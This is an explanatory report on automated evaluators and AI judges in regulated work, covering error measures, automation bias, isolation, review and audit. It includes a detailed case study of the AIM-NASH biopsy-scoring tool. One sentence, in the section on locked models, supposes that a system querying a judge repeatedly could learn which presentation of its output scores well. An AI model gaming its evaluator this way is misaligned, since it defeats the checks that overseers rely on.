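# Automated evaluators and AI judges in regulated settings: controls, accountability and evidence

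## What automated evaluators are, how they err and how they are controlled

An automated evaluator is software that produces a judgement, such as a score, grade, flag or verdict. These programs mark essays, screen job applicants, sort reports of drug side effects and check documents against regulations. One of them, AIM-NASH, scores liver biopsies in drug trials, and pathologists accept or reject its scores, according to the US medicines regulator, the FDA (2025). Some evaluators apply rules that a programmer wrote. Others are statistical models trained on examples that people had graded. Newer evaluators run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. These are called AI judges, or "LLM-as-a-judge" in most of the research literature. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) traces their use to two 2023 projects that compared chatbots' answers.

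In regulated work, an automated evaluator's score has official consequences. A biopsy grade can help decide whether a clinical trial succeeded, and the trial's sponsor (the company or institution legally responsible for it) submits that result to a regulator. In a medicines factory, a defect flag falls under good manufacturing practice (GMP), the binding quality rules for making medicines.

Regulators therefore first ask what an evaluator is for. Its context of use is the stated task, population and role for which someone has shown that it works. For example, evidence that a tool reads biopsies from adults accurately does not show that it can do the same for children. The European Medicines Agency's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) lists a clear context of use among its ten principles and ties the amount of validation and oversight to it.

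### What evaluators judge

Some evaluators, such as exam markers and applicant screening tools, judge people. Each verdict affects a particular person, who may have a right to an explanation, an appeal or a human decision. Essay scorers process only text, but they belong in this group because their scores affect the pupil.

Other evaluators judge evidence, such as a tissue slide, a side-effect report or a photograph of a vial. Because no person is being graded who could dispute the result, an error may stay hidden until somebody looks for it. The patients it eventually affects may never learn that software was involved.

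Evaluators can also judge another AI's output, such as a machine-written summary of a patient's record. People use AI judges for this because there is too much generated text for the available experts to read. A particular problem with this use is that the judge may have the same blind spots as the AI it grades.

### False alarms, misses and the reference standard

An evaluator that looks for faults can flag something sound (a false positive) or miss a real fault (a false negative). Its sensitivity is the share of real faults it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound items it does not flag.

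Sensitivity and specificity can both be high while most of the evaluator's flags are wrong. For example, if 200 of 10,000 side-effect reports describe something serious, an evaluator with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity finds 190 of them and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 980 of the other 9,800. A reviewer who reads the flagged reports sees about five false alarms for every real case, which makes the real cases harder to notice. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and the right balance depends on the context of use.

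Testers count an evaluator's errors by comparing its judgements with a reference standard, usually the judgements of an expert panel. Some sources call this standard "ground truth", which overstates its reliability. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites a medical benchmark on which a group of AI judges agreed with clinicians at 0.47 and the clinicians agreed with one another at 0.43, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. When experts agree this little, a disagreement between the evaluator and the panel does not show which is wrong, and an evaluator that matches the panel also reproduces its mistakes.

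The European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an association of medicines inspectorates, have drafted rules for AI in drug manufacturing. PIC/S's *Annex 22* would require manufacturers to verify the labels on test data by a process that ensures a very high degree of correctness, for instance with several independent experts or a laboratory test. The evaluator would also have to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so a company would have to measure how often its own people are wrong.

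### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement with the reference standard flatters an evaluator whenever one answer is common. If 95% of items are sound, a program that passes everything agrees with the experts 95% of the time and has no value. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Plain kappa counts every disagreement equally. But medical grades and exam marks are ordered, and a grade that is off by two steps is usually worse than one that is off by one. Weighted kappa accounts for this by counting larger disagreements more heavily. In the invented example below, a panel and an evaluator each grade the same 100 slides.

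| Panel's grade | Evaluator: none | Evaluator: mild | Evaluator: severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 8 | 2 | 50 |
| Mild | 8 | 18 | 4 | 30 |
| Severe | 2 | 4 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |

The two agree on 72 slides. Two graders who assigned grades at random with these same totals would agree on 38 (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.38), so plain kappa is 0.34 / 0.62, or 0.55. Weighted kappa here uses one point for each step of disagreement. Twenty-four slides are one step apart and four are two steps apart, which makes 32 points. Random grading would put 42 slides one step apart and 20 two steps apart, which makes 82 points. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 32/82, or 0.61.

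If the totals and the 72 agreements stay the same but 16 of the 28 disagreements are two steps wide, plain kappa stays at 0.55 and weighted kappa drops to 0.46. Many studies square the distances, which gives a weighted kappa of 0.67 for the earlier example and 0.38 for this one. A weighted kappa published without its weighting scheme is therefore hard to compare with another.

Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 AI judges. On MT-Bench, a widely used test of chatbot answers, they found 85% agreement with human raters but a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of only about 0.48. Part of the difference may come from their method, since the 85% excludes items that the human raters called a tie. On an evenly split two-way question, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. They also found two judges that gave nearly the same verdicts on every repetition but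 still favoured answers because of their position on the page. Repeatability is easy to measure, but it is not evidence that the verdicts are right.

### Drift and automation bias

Drift is a change in an evaluator's inputs or behaviour after it has been tested, and it may make the test results outdated. The cause can be mundane. Annex 22 gives the example of a change in the lighting under which a camera inspects products.

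People who work with an automated evaluator are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts the best-known measurement, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These percentages do not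 carry over to a hospital, because the system was simulated and users would probably soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases.

Training does not remove the effect either. In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course in AI worked through six written cases and could consult a chatbot's recommendations if they wished. Half of the physicians received recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. They scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose recommendations had no planted errors. No group worked without AI, so the trial does not show how the physicians would have done alone.

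The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants checked AI suggestions in a labelling task. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work.

### Isolation

Organisations control an evaluator through three layers: isolation, human checkpoints and audit. Isolation means keeping the evaluator, its test data and its operators independent of what it evaluates and the people who built it. Isolation takes four forms.

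The simplest control is to keep the test data away from the developers. A developer who has seen the data can tune the evaluator to it, perhaps without meaning to, and the test score is then a poor guide to performance on new cases. Annex 22 sets out the safeguards in unusual detail. Where a company splits test data from a larger pool, the developers must never have had access to the test portion, a log must record each access, and no copies may exist elsewhere. The company also records how many times it has used the data. Staff who have seen the test data do not help train the model. If an organisation is too small to separate these roles, they do so only alongside a colleague who has not seen the data.

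A second form, used when the evaluator judges another AI, is to choose a judge from a different model family. The evidence for doing this is weaker than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, regardless of who made them.

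Using judges from different model families is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't guarantee that they will avoid the same errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) compared pairs drawn from 15 models on the same true and false claims, reading the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Pairing across families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the verdicts. Even a change of technology may not help much, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that two different kinds of automated judge made correlated errors.

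Third, the operator can use a locked model, which doesn't change after validation, and keep it out of reach of the system it evaluates. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) held the answers fixed and swapped the judge. Moving up one size within a model family raised accuracy on a test set from 46% to 62%, while moving between consecutive releases of another family brought no reliable gain. An operator would need a new test to know which result to expect. Locking the model prevents unannounced changes of this kind, but not drift in the inputs.

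Locking an evaluator also does not prevent a system from influencing verdicts through the text being evaluated. One of the stronger judges in the same study still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when Yang and colleagues reversed the order of the two answers. A system that can query such a judge repeatedly could learn which presentation scores well.

The last form is organisational. The people who test and run the evaluator should not depend on those who profit from its verdicts, and they need the power to act on what they find. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, examined the case in its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). Ofqual had an external advisory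 group that could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help with a review, it was asked to sign non-disclosure agreements.

### Human checkpoints

At a human checkpoint, a named person must review, accept or reject the evaluator's output before it takes effect. The person may review every output, only the exceptions, or a sample.

Reviewing every output is the strictest arrangement and the slowest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that such review becomes rubber-stamping when throughput is high. A reviewer who must approve 400 verdicts in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each.

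Reviewing only exceptions saves labour. The evaluator attaches a confidence score to each verdict, and cases below a threshold go to a person as "undecided", an option that Annex 22 also suggests. The weakness is that no one reviews wrong verdicts with high confidence scores. The EDPS lists the belief that automated systems will hand over unusual cases as a common error in planning human oversight.

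A reviewer who checks a sample sees a fixed share of outputs of all kinds and can easily miss rare errors. If 1% of verdicts are wrong and the reviewer checks 100 of them, even a reviewer who never errs has a 37% chance of seeing no wrong verdicts. The remaining outputs take effect without review, so sampling protects them only in the way an audit would.

Whichever arrangement an organisation picks, the presence of a person is weak evidence of effective oversight. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), cites European guidelines under which a decision still counts as solely automated if someone routinely applies the machine's result without actually influencing it. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI in drug development, proposes treating human review as a control that itself requires validation, because it has its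 own timing, effectiveness and ways of failing.

EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes practical measures such as workload limits, authority to halt the whole system, and a record of every override. The override rate alone is ambiguous, because a reviewer who never overrules the evaluator may have an excellent evaluator or may have stopped reading. To help distinguish these cases, the checklist also includes planting errors and measuring how many the reviewer catches.

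Better presentation can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of 72 physicians in which a statement of the chatbot's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation raised scores by 7.6 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise (1.4 to 13.9 points), and the ratings came from three other language models, so the physicians were relying on a second set of automated evaluators.

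### Audit

An audit is a later check of the evaluator's decisions and records by someone who did not make them. Auditors can see patterns that are not visible in any single verdict. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose tool read reports of manufacturing deviations and proposed a risk class for each, which the quality team approved. A periodic review then compared several months of results by site and found that one site had never had a deviation rated above medium risk, though some should have been rated high. The tool had learned from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging, and the tool rated events low or medium when words such as "sterile" were missing. This is one consultant's account of an unnamed company, but it is easy to believe that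 the errors went unnoticed, because each classification had looked plausible to the person approving it.

An audit needs an audit trail, which is a record of inputs, outputs, versions and human actions. Without one, auditors cannot explain a strange result. For example, when Yang and colleagues had pairs of AI judges debate, accuracy rose by as much as 32 percentage points. But their program had entered "A" whenever it could not read a first-round verdict and had kept no record of how often that happened, so they could not tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

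### What two layers catch together

Suppose an evaluator misses 5% of faulty items and a human reviewer, who checks every item, misses 20%. If the misses are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%, of faulty items. Out of 10,000 faulty items, the evaluator misses 500 and the reviewer catches 400 of those, leaving 100 undetected.

Independence is a strong assumption, because the faults the evaluator misses are often the hard ones, and the reviewer may relax when no flag appears (the error of omission described above). If the reviewer misses 80% of the faults the evaluator missed, but still misses 20% of faults overall, then 4% of faults (0.05 × 0.80) get through, which is 400 items instead of 100. A test of the reviewer alone would not reveal the difference, because the reviewer's average miss rate is the same in both cases.

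Gorbett and colleagues give the general formula, for two checkers with miss rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between their misses:

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The combined miss rate can never exceed the better checker's own, here 5%. With these numbers, a correlation of 0.34 produces the 4%, and at 0.46 the reviewer catches no additional errors. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family. That figure does not directly measure the correlation between a person and a program, so an organisation would have to test the two together, as the EMA principles ask.

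The number of faults that get through also depends on the type of checkpoint. A reviewer who sees only flagged items, however attentive, misses every fault that the evaluator left unflagged, so the full 5% gets through. If auditors later examine a tenth of the passed items and make no mistakes, they will find about 40 of the 400 faults. Correcting those 40 would repair little of the damage, but they may be enough to reveal a common cause.

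### Who may have to answer

When a fault passes all the layers of control, several parties may have to answer for it. The developer built the evaluator and chose its training data. The deploying organisation, which may be a trial sponsor, a manufacturer, an employer or a school authority, decided to use it for the task and set up the checkpoints. The reviewer accepted the output, sometimes with little time and no real power to refuse. An auditor may have examined the records and found nothing wrong, and a regulator may have approved the tool or the process around it.

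The Global Privacy Assembly (2025), the international forum of data protection authorities, recalls its earlier call for each decision process to have an identified person with whom people can raise concerns and who can start a human review. Naming a contact does not determine who pays or loses a licence. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) describes accountability for harm in diagnosis as legally unresolved, because the EU's AI Act requires monitoring and traceability but does not specify how responsibility is divided when a person and a program reach a decision together.

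## AIM-NASH: software that scores liver biopsies in drug trials

AIM-NASH is a program from the Boston company PathAI that scores liver biopsies in trials of drugs for metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH), formerly called non-alcoholic steatohepatitis (NASH). In this disease, a build-up of fat in the liver leads to inflammation and scarring, and in some patients to cirrhosis or liver cancer. AIM-NASH is the first AI-based method that the EMA has qualified for drug development, and the first AI drug development tool that the FDA has qualified. The case is unusually well documented because the EMA published its full assessment along with the company's answers to the agency's questions.

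### Why biopsy scores decide a trial

To score a biopsy, a pathologist examines two stained sections of the tissue. The first shows three signs of active disease: steatosis (fat in the liver cells, graded 0 to 3), lobular inflammation (0 to 3) and hepatocellular ballooning (swollen, damaged cells, 0 to 2). The sum of the three grades is the activity score. The second section shows fibrosis, or scarring, which runs from stage F0 (none) to F4 (cirrhosis).

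Many trials admit only patients with an activity score of at least 4, including at least one point for each sign, and fibrosis at stage F2 or F3. Months later the patients have a second biopsy. The drug counts as having worked in a patient if the disease has "resolved" (no ballooning and little or no inflammation) without worse fibrosis, or if fibrosis has fallen by at least one stage without a worse activity score. A one-point difference can therefore determine whether a patient enters a trial or counts as a success. Regulators accept these improvements as grounds for an early approval, before anyone knows whether the drug prevents liver failure.

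Pathologists often disagree when they score liver biopsies. EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) cites a study by Davison and colleagues in which the weighted kappa between pathologists was 0.61 for steatosis, 0.52 for ballooning, 0.48 for fibrosis and 0.33 for inflammation. When a pathologist in that study read the same slides twice, the kappa for inflammation was only 0.23.

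Older studies by Kleiner and colleagues found better agreement, including a kappa of 0.84 for fibrosis, but the figures are hard to compare. The EMA's opinion states that Kleiner's team used linear weights, as Davison's did. PathAI had already corrected this in its *Follow-up Qualification List of Issues Response*, dated January 2024. Kleiner's team had used squared distances, which tend to give higher values. The error counts against AIM-NASH because the EMA then remarked that the tool's kappas for fibrosis and steatosis were lower than Kleiner's.

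To reduce this noise, a sponsor can use a panel, in which two pathologists score each biopsy separately and a third settles their disagreements. The EMA calls the method widely used, but the developers' paper, *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials*, reports that trials have not widely adopted it. Panels are expensive, and they can still disagree with each other. In a study by Sanyal and colleagues, two panels of three experts scored the same 100 biopsies, and the agreement between the panels, measured by linearly weighted kappa, was 0.71 for fibrosis and 0.46 for inflammation.

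### From slide to score

A laboratory first scans both sections at 40-fold magnification and uploads the images to PathAI's platform. One neural network marks artefacts, such as tissue folds and blurred areas, so that later steps can exclude them. Other networks then label each pixel as fat, inflammation, ballooning, scar tissue or something else. This step, called segmentation, produces coloured overlays that a pathologist can switch on and off. PathAI trained these networks on 116,346 annotations drawn by 76 pathologists.

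A second group of networks turns the labelled image into four scores. These are graph neural networks, which represent the tissue as connected regions and can therefore use the arrangement of scar tissue as well as its amount. Ten liver pathologists supplied the scores for training. Since some pathologists grade more strictly than others, the networks learn a separate correction for each of them:

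score from pathologist *j* on slide *i* = underlying score of slide *i* + bias of pathologist *j*

When the tool scores a new slide, it leaves out the bias term. This removes the effect of any one reader's habits, but not an error that all ten readers share, because nothing in the training data would reveal it.

In the last step, a pathologist checks that the sample is usable, looks for signs of other diseases, and accepts or rejects each of the four scores. In the workflow that the EMA assessed, the pathologist accepts any score within one point of their own. If the difference is two points or more, a second pathologist reviews the slide. In the rare cases where the two still disagree, the first pathologist's score is final.

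### What the regulators qualified

The EMA's human medicines committee adopted its opinion on 27 February 2025, and the FDA announced its decision on 8 December 2025. With qualification, sponsors don't each have to prove the method again. According to VPH Institute's *EMA qualifies first artificial intelligence tool to diagnose inflammatory liver disease*, the committee can now accept evidence from the tool as scientifically valid in applications for MASH treatments.

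The EMA's agreed context of use limits AIM-NASH to aiding "a single central pathologist" in phase 2 and phase 3 MASH trials, both in enrolling patients and in assessing biopsy-based outcomes. The EMA left out its use for judging progression to cirrhosis as a final endpoint because the validation studies were not designed to test that. According to PathAI's *A New Path Forward*, the FDA's version also covers enrolment, as well as biopsy endpoints for accelerated approval. Fierce Biotech's *FDA qualifies 1st AI drug development tool for reading MASH images* reported that, at the time of its decision, the FDA had not cleared the program for diagnosing patients outside trials.

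The context of use also specifies one scanner model, the Aperio AT2. PathAI had tested the tool only on images from that scanner, and a different model could change colours or compression in ways that shift the scores.

The EMA expects one pathologist aided by AIM-NASH to replace a panel of three. A trial that makes this change loses two independent human readings of each biopsy, so the quality of the remaining pathologist's review matters more.

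### The test data and the lock

PathAI tested the model in two stages before locking it. The first test used biopsies from a trial that was not used in training. According to the EMA's summary, the company set its acceptance criteria in advance, but according to a later passage in the same document, nobody had documented them before this test.

The second test, on the held-out set, did have criteria fixed beforehand. It used 250 cases from two other trials, one run by Gilead and one by Novo Nordisk. The tool's agreement with the consensus of three pathologists was 0.70 for fibrosis and 0.49 for ballooning, compared with 0.65 and 0.39 among the pathologists themselves. The set was well isolated, but not completely, because PathAI used the tool's own scores to select slides so that each fibrosis stage would have about 50 cases.

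PathAI locked the model after this test, but the lock allows small changes. During the held-out evaluation, PathAI updated the program from version 1.0.0 to 1.1.0. It judged the change low risk and did not repeat the evaluation, though a later check on 20 sets of slides gave equivalent results. The company also classed three later updates as low risk, in part after retesting on a limited number of slides. The EMA agreed with these classifications.

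The final clinical validation may also have reused a source of test data, since both it and the held-out set include biopsies from a Novo Nordisk phase 2 trial of semaglutide in patients without cirrhosis. Any overlap would be less serious than overlap with the training data, because the held-out results were used only to decide whether the model was ready to lock.

### Agreement with the expert panel

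The clinical validation tested the tool together with its human review step. PathAI included 1,501 biopsies from three completed trials. The reference standard came from two panels, each with two expert readers and a third who settled disagreements without seeing the first two scores. Eight other pathologists scored the biopsies by hand, with at least three reading each case. Six more pathologists worked with AIM-NASH, and each case received one final assisted score.

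The table shows linearly weighted kappas against the panel's scores, as the EMA reports them. The last column comes from a separate analysis in which no pathologist reviewed the tool's output.

| Feature | Assisted pathologist | Manual reading | Difference (95% interval) | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.677 | 0.674 | 0.003 (−0.026 to 0.038) | 0.675 |
| Lobular inflammation | 0.419 | 0.297 | 0.123 (0.069 to 0.173) | 0.416 |
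| Ballooning | 0.563 | 0.414 | 0.150 (0.104 to 0.194) | 0.562 |
| Fibrosis | 0.653 | 0.645 | 0.008 (−0.026 to 0.039) | 0.636 |

The study was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. PathAI set the margin at 0.1, so the lower end of each interval had to stay above −0.1. The company argued that 0.1 is half the width of the bands into which researchers usually sort kappas ("moderate", "strong" and so on), and that pairs of experts differ by about that much. The margin is generous for a feature on which manual readers reach only 0.297, but all four results would also have met a margin of 0.03.

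Assisted pathologists were better than manual readers on inflammation and ballooning and about equal on the other two features. The inflammation result is less impressive because the tool's lead came from manual readers doing worse on this set of slides. In an earlier study of 607 biopsies, the tool alone scored 0.412 on inflammation and manual readers scored 0.402. In the clinical validation, the tool's score hardly changed, while the manual readers' score fell to 0.297. When the EMA asked about this, PathAI cited the larger and more varied set of biopsies and figures for fibrosis, which are weak evidence about inflammation, and the agency accepted the answer.

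The tool is supposed to replace a panel, so comparing it with individual readers also leaves part of the question unanswered. At the EMA's request, PathAI combined the manual reads into a second, statistical panel. *Analytical and Clinical Validation of AIM-NASH*, by Pulaski, Harrison and colleagues, reports that the two panels agreed with each other at 0.75 on steatosis and 0.72 on fibrosis, while assisted pathologists agreed with the reference panel at 0.68 and 0.65. The differences on inflammation and ballooning were small. All four results counted as non-inferior, but the difference on fibrosis, the feature that best predicts patient outcomes, came close to the non-inferiority margin.

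All of these figures measure agreement with experts who read biopsies in the conventional way. In *The Asian Pacific Association of the Study of the Liver expert survey*, most of the 23 liver specialists called that method an imperfect tool for evaluating the disease. PathAI funded the validation study, recruited the readers from its own network of contractors, and chose the panel members partly on the results of their earlier work for the company. The readers could hardly have favoured the tool when scoring without it, but the reference standard may reflect a style of grading that PathAI already preferred.

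### Reproducibility

AIM-NASH's clearest advantage is its consistency. PathAI had 150 biopsies scanned on the same machine on three different days, and the scores matched in 93% to 96% of comparisons, depending on the feature. The program gave identical scores when it processed the same images five times, so any variation comes from the scanning.

Scores varied more when three laboratories scanned the same slides, each with its own Aperio AT2 scanner. Agreement was 91% for ballooning, 87% for fibrosis, 86% for steatosis and 85% for inflammation. PathAI had aimed to show with statistical confidence that agreement was above 85%, and did so only for ballooning. In the same research, pairs of manual readers agreed less often, at 56% for ballooning, 62% for fibrosis, 70% for steatosis and 45% for inflammation.

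AIM-NASH's fibrosis stage changed for about one slide in eight when a different laboratory scanned the slide. If a trial sends patients' first biopsies to one laboratory and their second biopsies to another, some of the apparent improvements will come from the change of laboratory. The EMA advises trials to standardise staining and scanning as far as possible.

### Low fibrosis stages and trial entry

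The average kappa for fibrosis hides an uneven performance. PathAI's answers to the EMA include the full comparison between the panel and the assisted pathologists:

| Panel's stage | Assisted: F0 | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F0 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| F1 | 34 | 59 | 62 | 15 | 0 | 170 |
| F2 | 8 | 70 | 177 | 128 | 1 | 384 |
| F3 | 0 | 6 | 55 | 444 | 54 | 559 |
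| F4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 61 | 242 | 304 |

Assisted pathologists agreed with the panel on 59 of the 170 biopsies it placed at F1 (35%), while manual readers agreed on 60%. The likely cause of the lower agreement is the training data, which came mostly from patients with advanced fibrosis because those are the patients trials admit. Only 12 biopsies were at F0, too few to support any conclusion.

The panel placed 943 biopsies at F2 or F3, the usual range for trial entry, and the assisted pathologists placed 944 there, but only 804 biopsies were in both groups. Enrolment based on the assisted readings would have included 140 biopsies that the panel put outside the range, 77 of them at F1, and excluded 139 that the panel put inside it. Compared with manual readers, assisted pathologists were 9.3 percentage points better at recognising F2 and F3 and 8.6 points worse at excluding everything else. The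 EMA concluded that the tool would place more patients in these stages than manual reading does. The proportions in a real trial would differ, since this collection includes follow-up biopsies and a trial in patients with cirrhosis.

Weakness at F1 also affects how trials measure success, because a drug that works well will move patients from F2 to F1, where the tool agrees least with the experts. PathAI examined this with pairs of biopsies from two trials. Fibrosis improved in 21.2% of patients by the panel's scores, and in 24.4% by both the assisted pathologists' scores and the average manual reader's, so the tool did not distort the overall rate by much.

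The readings agreed less about which patients had improved. Assisted pathologists and the panel gave the same answer for 77.7% of patients. Because most patients don't improve, two readings made at random with these rates would agree on about 65% of patients, which makes kappa roughly 0.37. The same calculation gives about 0.41 for the average manual reader. Both methods can estimate how many patients improved, but neither is good at identifying which ones did.

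### The overlay study

PathAI tested the coloured overlays separately because pathologists are meant to use them when they check a score. For each feature, three pathologists looked at 160 small areas of tissue and judged whether the overlay had marked enough of the feature. The company required the confidence interval for the success rate to lie entirely above 85%. The ballooning overlay missed this target, with a rate of 87% and an interval from 83% to 91%. The overlays for the other features met the target, and none of them marked too much tissue too often.

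The study formally failed, mainly because one pathologist saw ballooned cells that neither the other two nor the software recognised. All three pathologists saw ballooning in only 55% of the areas where at least one of them did. The EMA noted the failure but expected it to have little effect on the tool as a whole, because a pathologist also reads the slide. That argument relies on the pathologist to catch what the software misses, even though the pathologist uses the software's overlays to read the slide. The overlays come from the same networks that feed the scores, so a cell that the software overlooks will be missing from both the overlay and the score.

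### What the pathologist's review adds

In the clinical validation, the pathologist's review changed the results very little. The result for steatosis rose from 0.675 with the tool alone to 0.677 with a pathologist, while inflammation rose by 0.003 and ballooning by 0.001. Fibrosis rose from 0.636 to 0.653, but part of that gain may come from leaving out difficult slides, since the assisted analysis covered 23 fewer biopsies.

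The reviewing pathologists often disagreed with the tool, recording a one-point difference in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the feature. But Pulaski and colleagues state that a reviewer could change a score only if it was at least two points off, which occurred in 0.3% to 1.8% of cases. In the remaining disagreements, the tool's score stood.

In the fibrosis table, the assisted score and the panel's score differed in 497 cases, 465 of them by a single stage. Under this rule, even a reviewer who saw exactly what the panel saw could have corrected almost none of those 465. Yet a one-stage change in fibrosis is what counts as success in a trial. If the tool's scores show no change but the pathologist believes the patient has improved by one stage, the workflow keeps the tool's result.

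Pathologists can reject an AIM-NASH score only if they differ from it by at least two points, because letting them adjust every score by a point would bring back the variation that the tool is meant to remove. The EMA accepted this threshold as a way to reduce individual bias and left the exact steps after a rejection to each trial's protocol. PathAI itself raised the concern that a consistent one-point error, which pathologists could not override, might hide patients who had responded, but it found no such loss in the two trials it checked. The threshold reduces human control to gain consistency, and a sponsor should describe it that way instead of presenting the pathologist as a check on every score.

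The same rule explains why assisted pathologists agreed so closely with each other in the validation. Reviewers who start from the same score and may not move it by one point will nearly always finish with the same score. When several assisted pathologists reviewed the same 79 slides, the kappas between them ranged from 0.91 to 1, with perfect agreement on inflammation. Between manual readers, the kappas for inflammation ranged from −0.05 to 0.47. The close agreement among assisted readers does not show that the tool helps them see the right answer, because their agreement with the expert panel on inflammation was only 0.42. The rule is also enough to explain the close agreement without anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees.

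Anchoring may still have affected the reviewers' recorded opinions. On fibrosis, the panel, which worked without the tool, differed from the assisted score in 35% of cases. The reviewers, who saw the tool's score first, disagreed with it in at most 24%. We would expect such a gap if anchoring occurred, but it is weak evidence because the reviewers and panel members were different people and a panel reaches its scores differently.

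Two of the automation bias experiments described earlier give better reason for concern. In one, physicians trained in AI still did worse when a chatbot gave them some wrong recommendations. In the other, people checking AI labels left more errors uncorrected when fixing them took extra work. Rejecting an AIM-NASH score also takes extra work, because it brings in a second pathologist and the two sometimes have to discuss the score, whereas accepting it ends the task. Neither experiment involved liver biopsies, and specialists who read slides all day may be less likely to accept a wrong score than the participants were to accept wrong AI output.

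PathAI or a sponsor could test whether reviewers catch the tool's errors by planting some, as the EDPS checklist suggests, in this case by moving scores one or two points. The EMA's opinion describes no such test, so the very low rejection rate could mean either that the tool is seldom wrong by two points or that reviewers miss its errors. The comparison with the panel supports the first explanation for fibrosis, where only 32 of 1,429 assisted scores were that far off. But a reviewer either failed to reject or introduced each of those 32 errors, and without planted errors nobody knows how many others a reviewer would catch if the tool began to fail.

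The review has other uses that kappa does not measure. A pathologist can ask for a new stain or scan, notice a different liver disease, or decide that a biopsy is too small to score. The EMA also advises sponsors who use the tool in trials to check whether the drug's apparent effect depends on how they treat rejected slides. They would run the analysis once with the human scores for those slides and once with the tool's.

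### The FALCON 1 re-analysis

The choice of reader can determine whether a trial succeeds. In FALCON 1, a phase 2 trial, Bristol Myers Squibb tested the drug pegbelfermin in patients with stage F3 fibrosis. A patient counted as a responder after 24 weeks if fibrosis had improved by at least one stage without worse MASH, or if MASH had improved without worse fibrosis. Patients on the drug did somewhat better than those on placebo by the central pathologist's scores, but the difference was not statistically significant. It was significant when researchers later scored the same biopsies with AIM-NASH.

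Less noise could produce this result even if the drug's true effect is the same in both analyses. Suppose that a reader wrongly classifies some responders as non-responders and some non-responders as responders, at the same rates in both groups. Then:

observed difference = true difference × (1 − false negative rate − false positive rate)

If 40% of patients respond to a drug and 20% respond to placebo, the true difference is 20 percentage points. A reader who misclassifies 20% of responders and 20% of non-responders will report rates of 44% and 32%, a difference of only 12 points. The trial would need about three times as many patients to detect the effect with the same confidence. A more consistent reader could therefore help a small trial detect a benefit it would otherwise miss.

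But a significant result does not show that the reader was right. The re-analysis was done after the trial ended, and each additional way of scoring the biopsies makes it more likely that a significant difference will appear by chance. A tool could also respond to a tissue change that a drug causes but that does not help the patient. In this trial, AIM-NASH's agreement with the expert panel on steatosis was also 0.10 lower than that of manual readers, a larger gap than in the other trials.

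Re-analyses of four other trials offer some reassurance, because the tool did not always favour the drug. In a phase 2 trial of resmetirom, the activity score improved significantly by both methods, but the evidence was stronger with the central pathologist (p = 0.004) than with AIM-NASH (p = 0.03). In a semaglutide trial, AIM-NASH showed a clearer dose-response relation but made the lower doses look less effective. The conclusions of a second semaglutide trial and the phase 3 trial of resmetirom did not change. The EMA took the differences in both directions as a sign that the tool does not introduce systematic bias. Five trials are a small sample for that conclusion, and PathAI supplied all of them.

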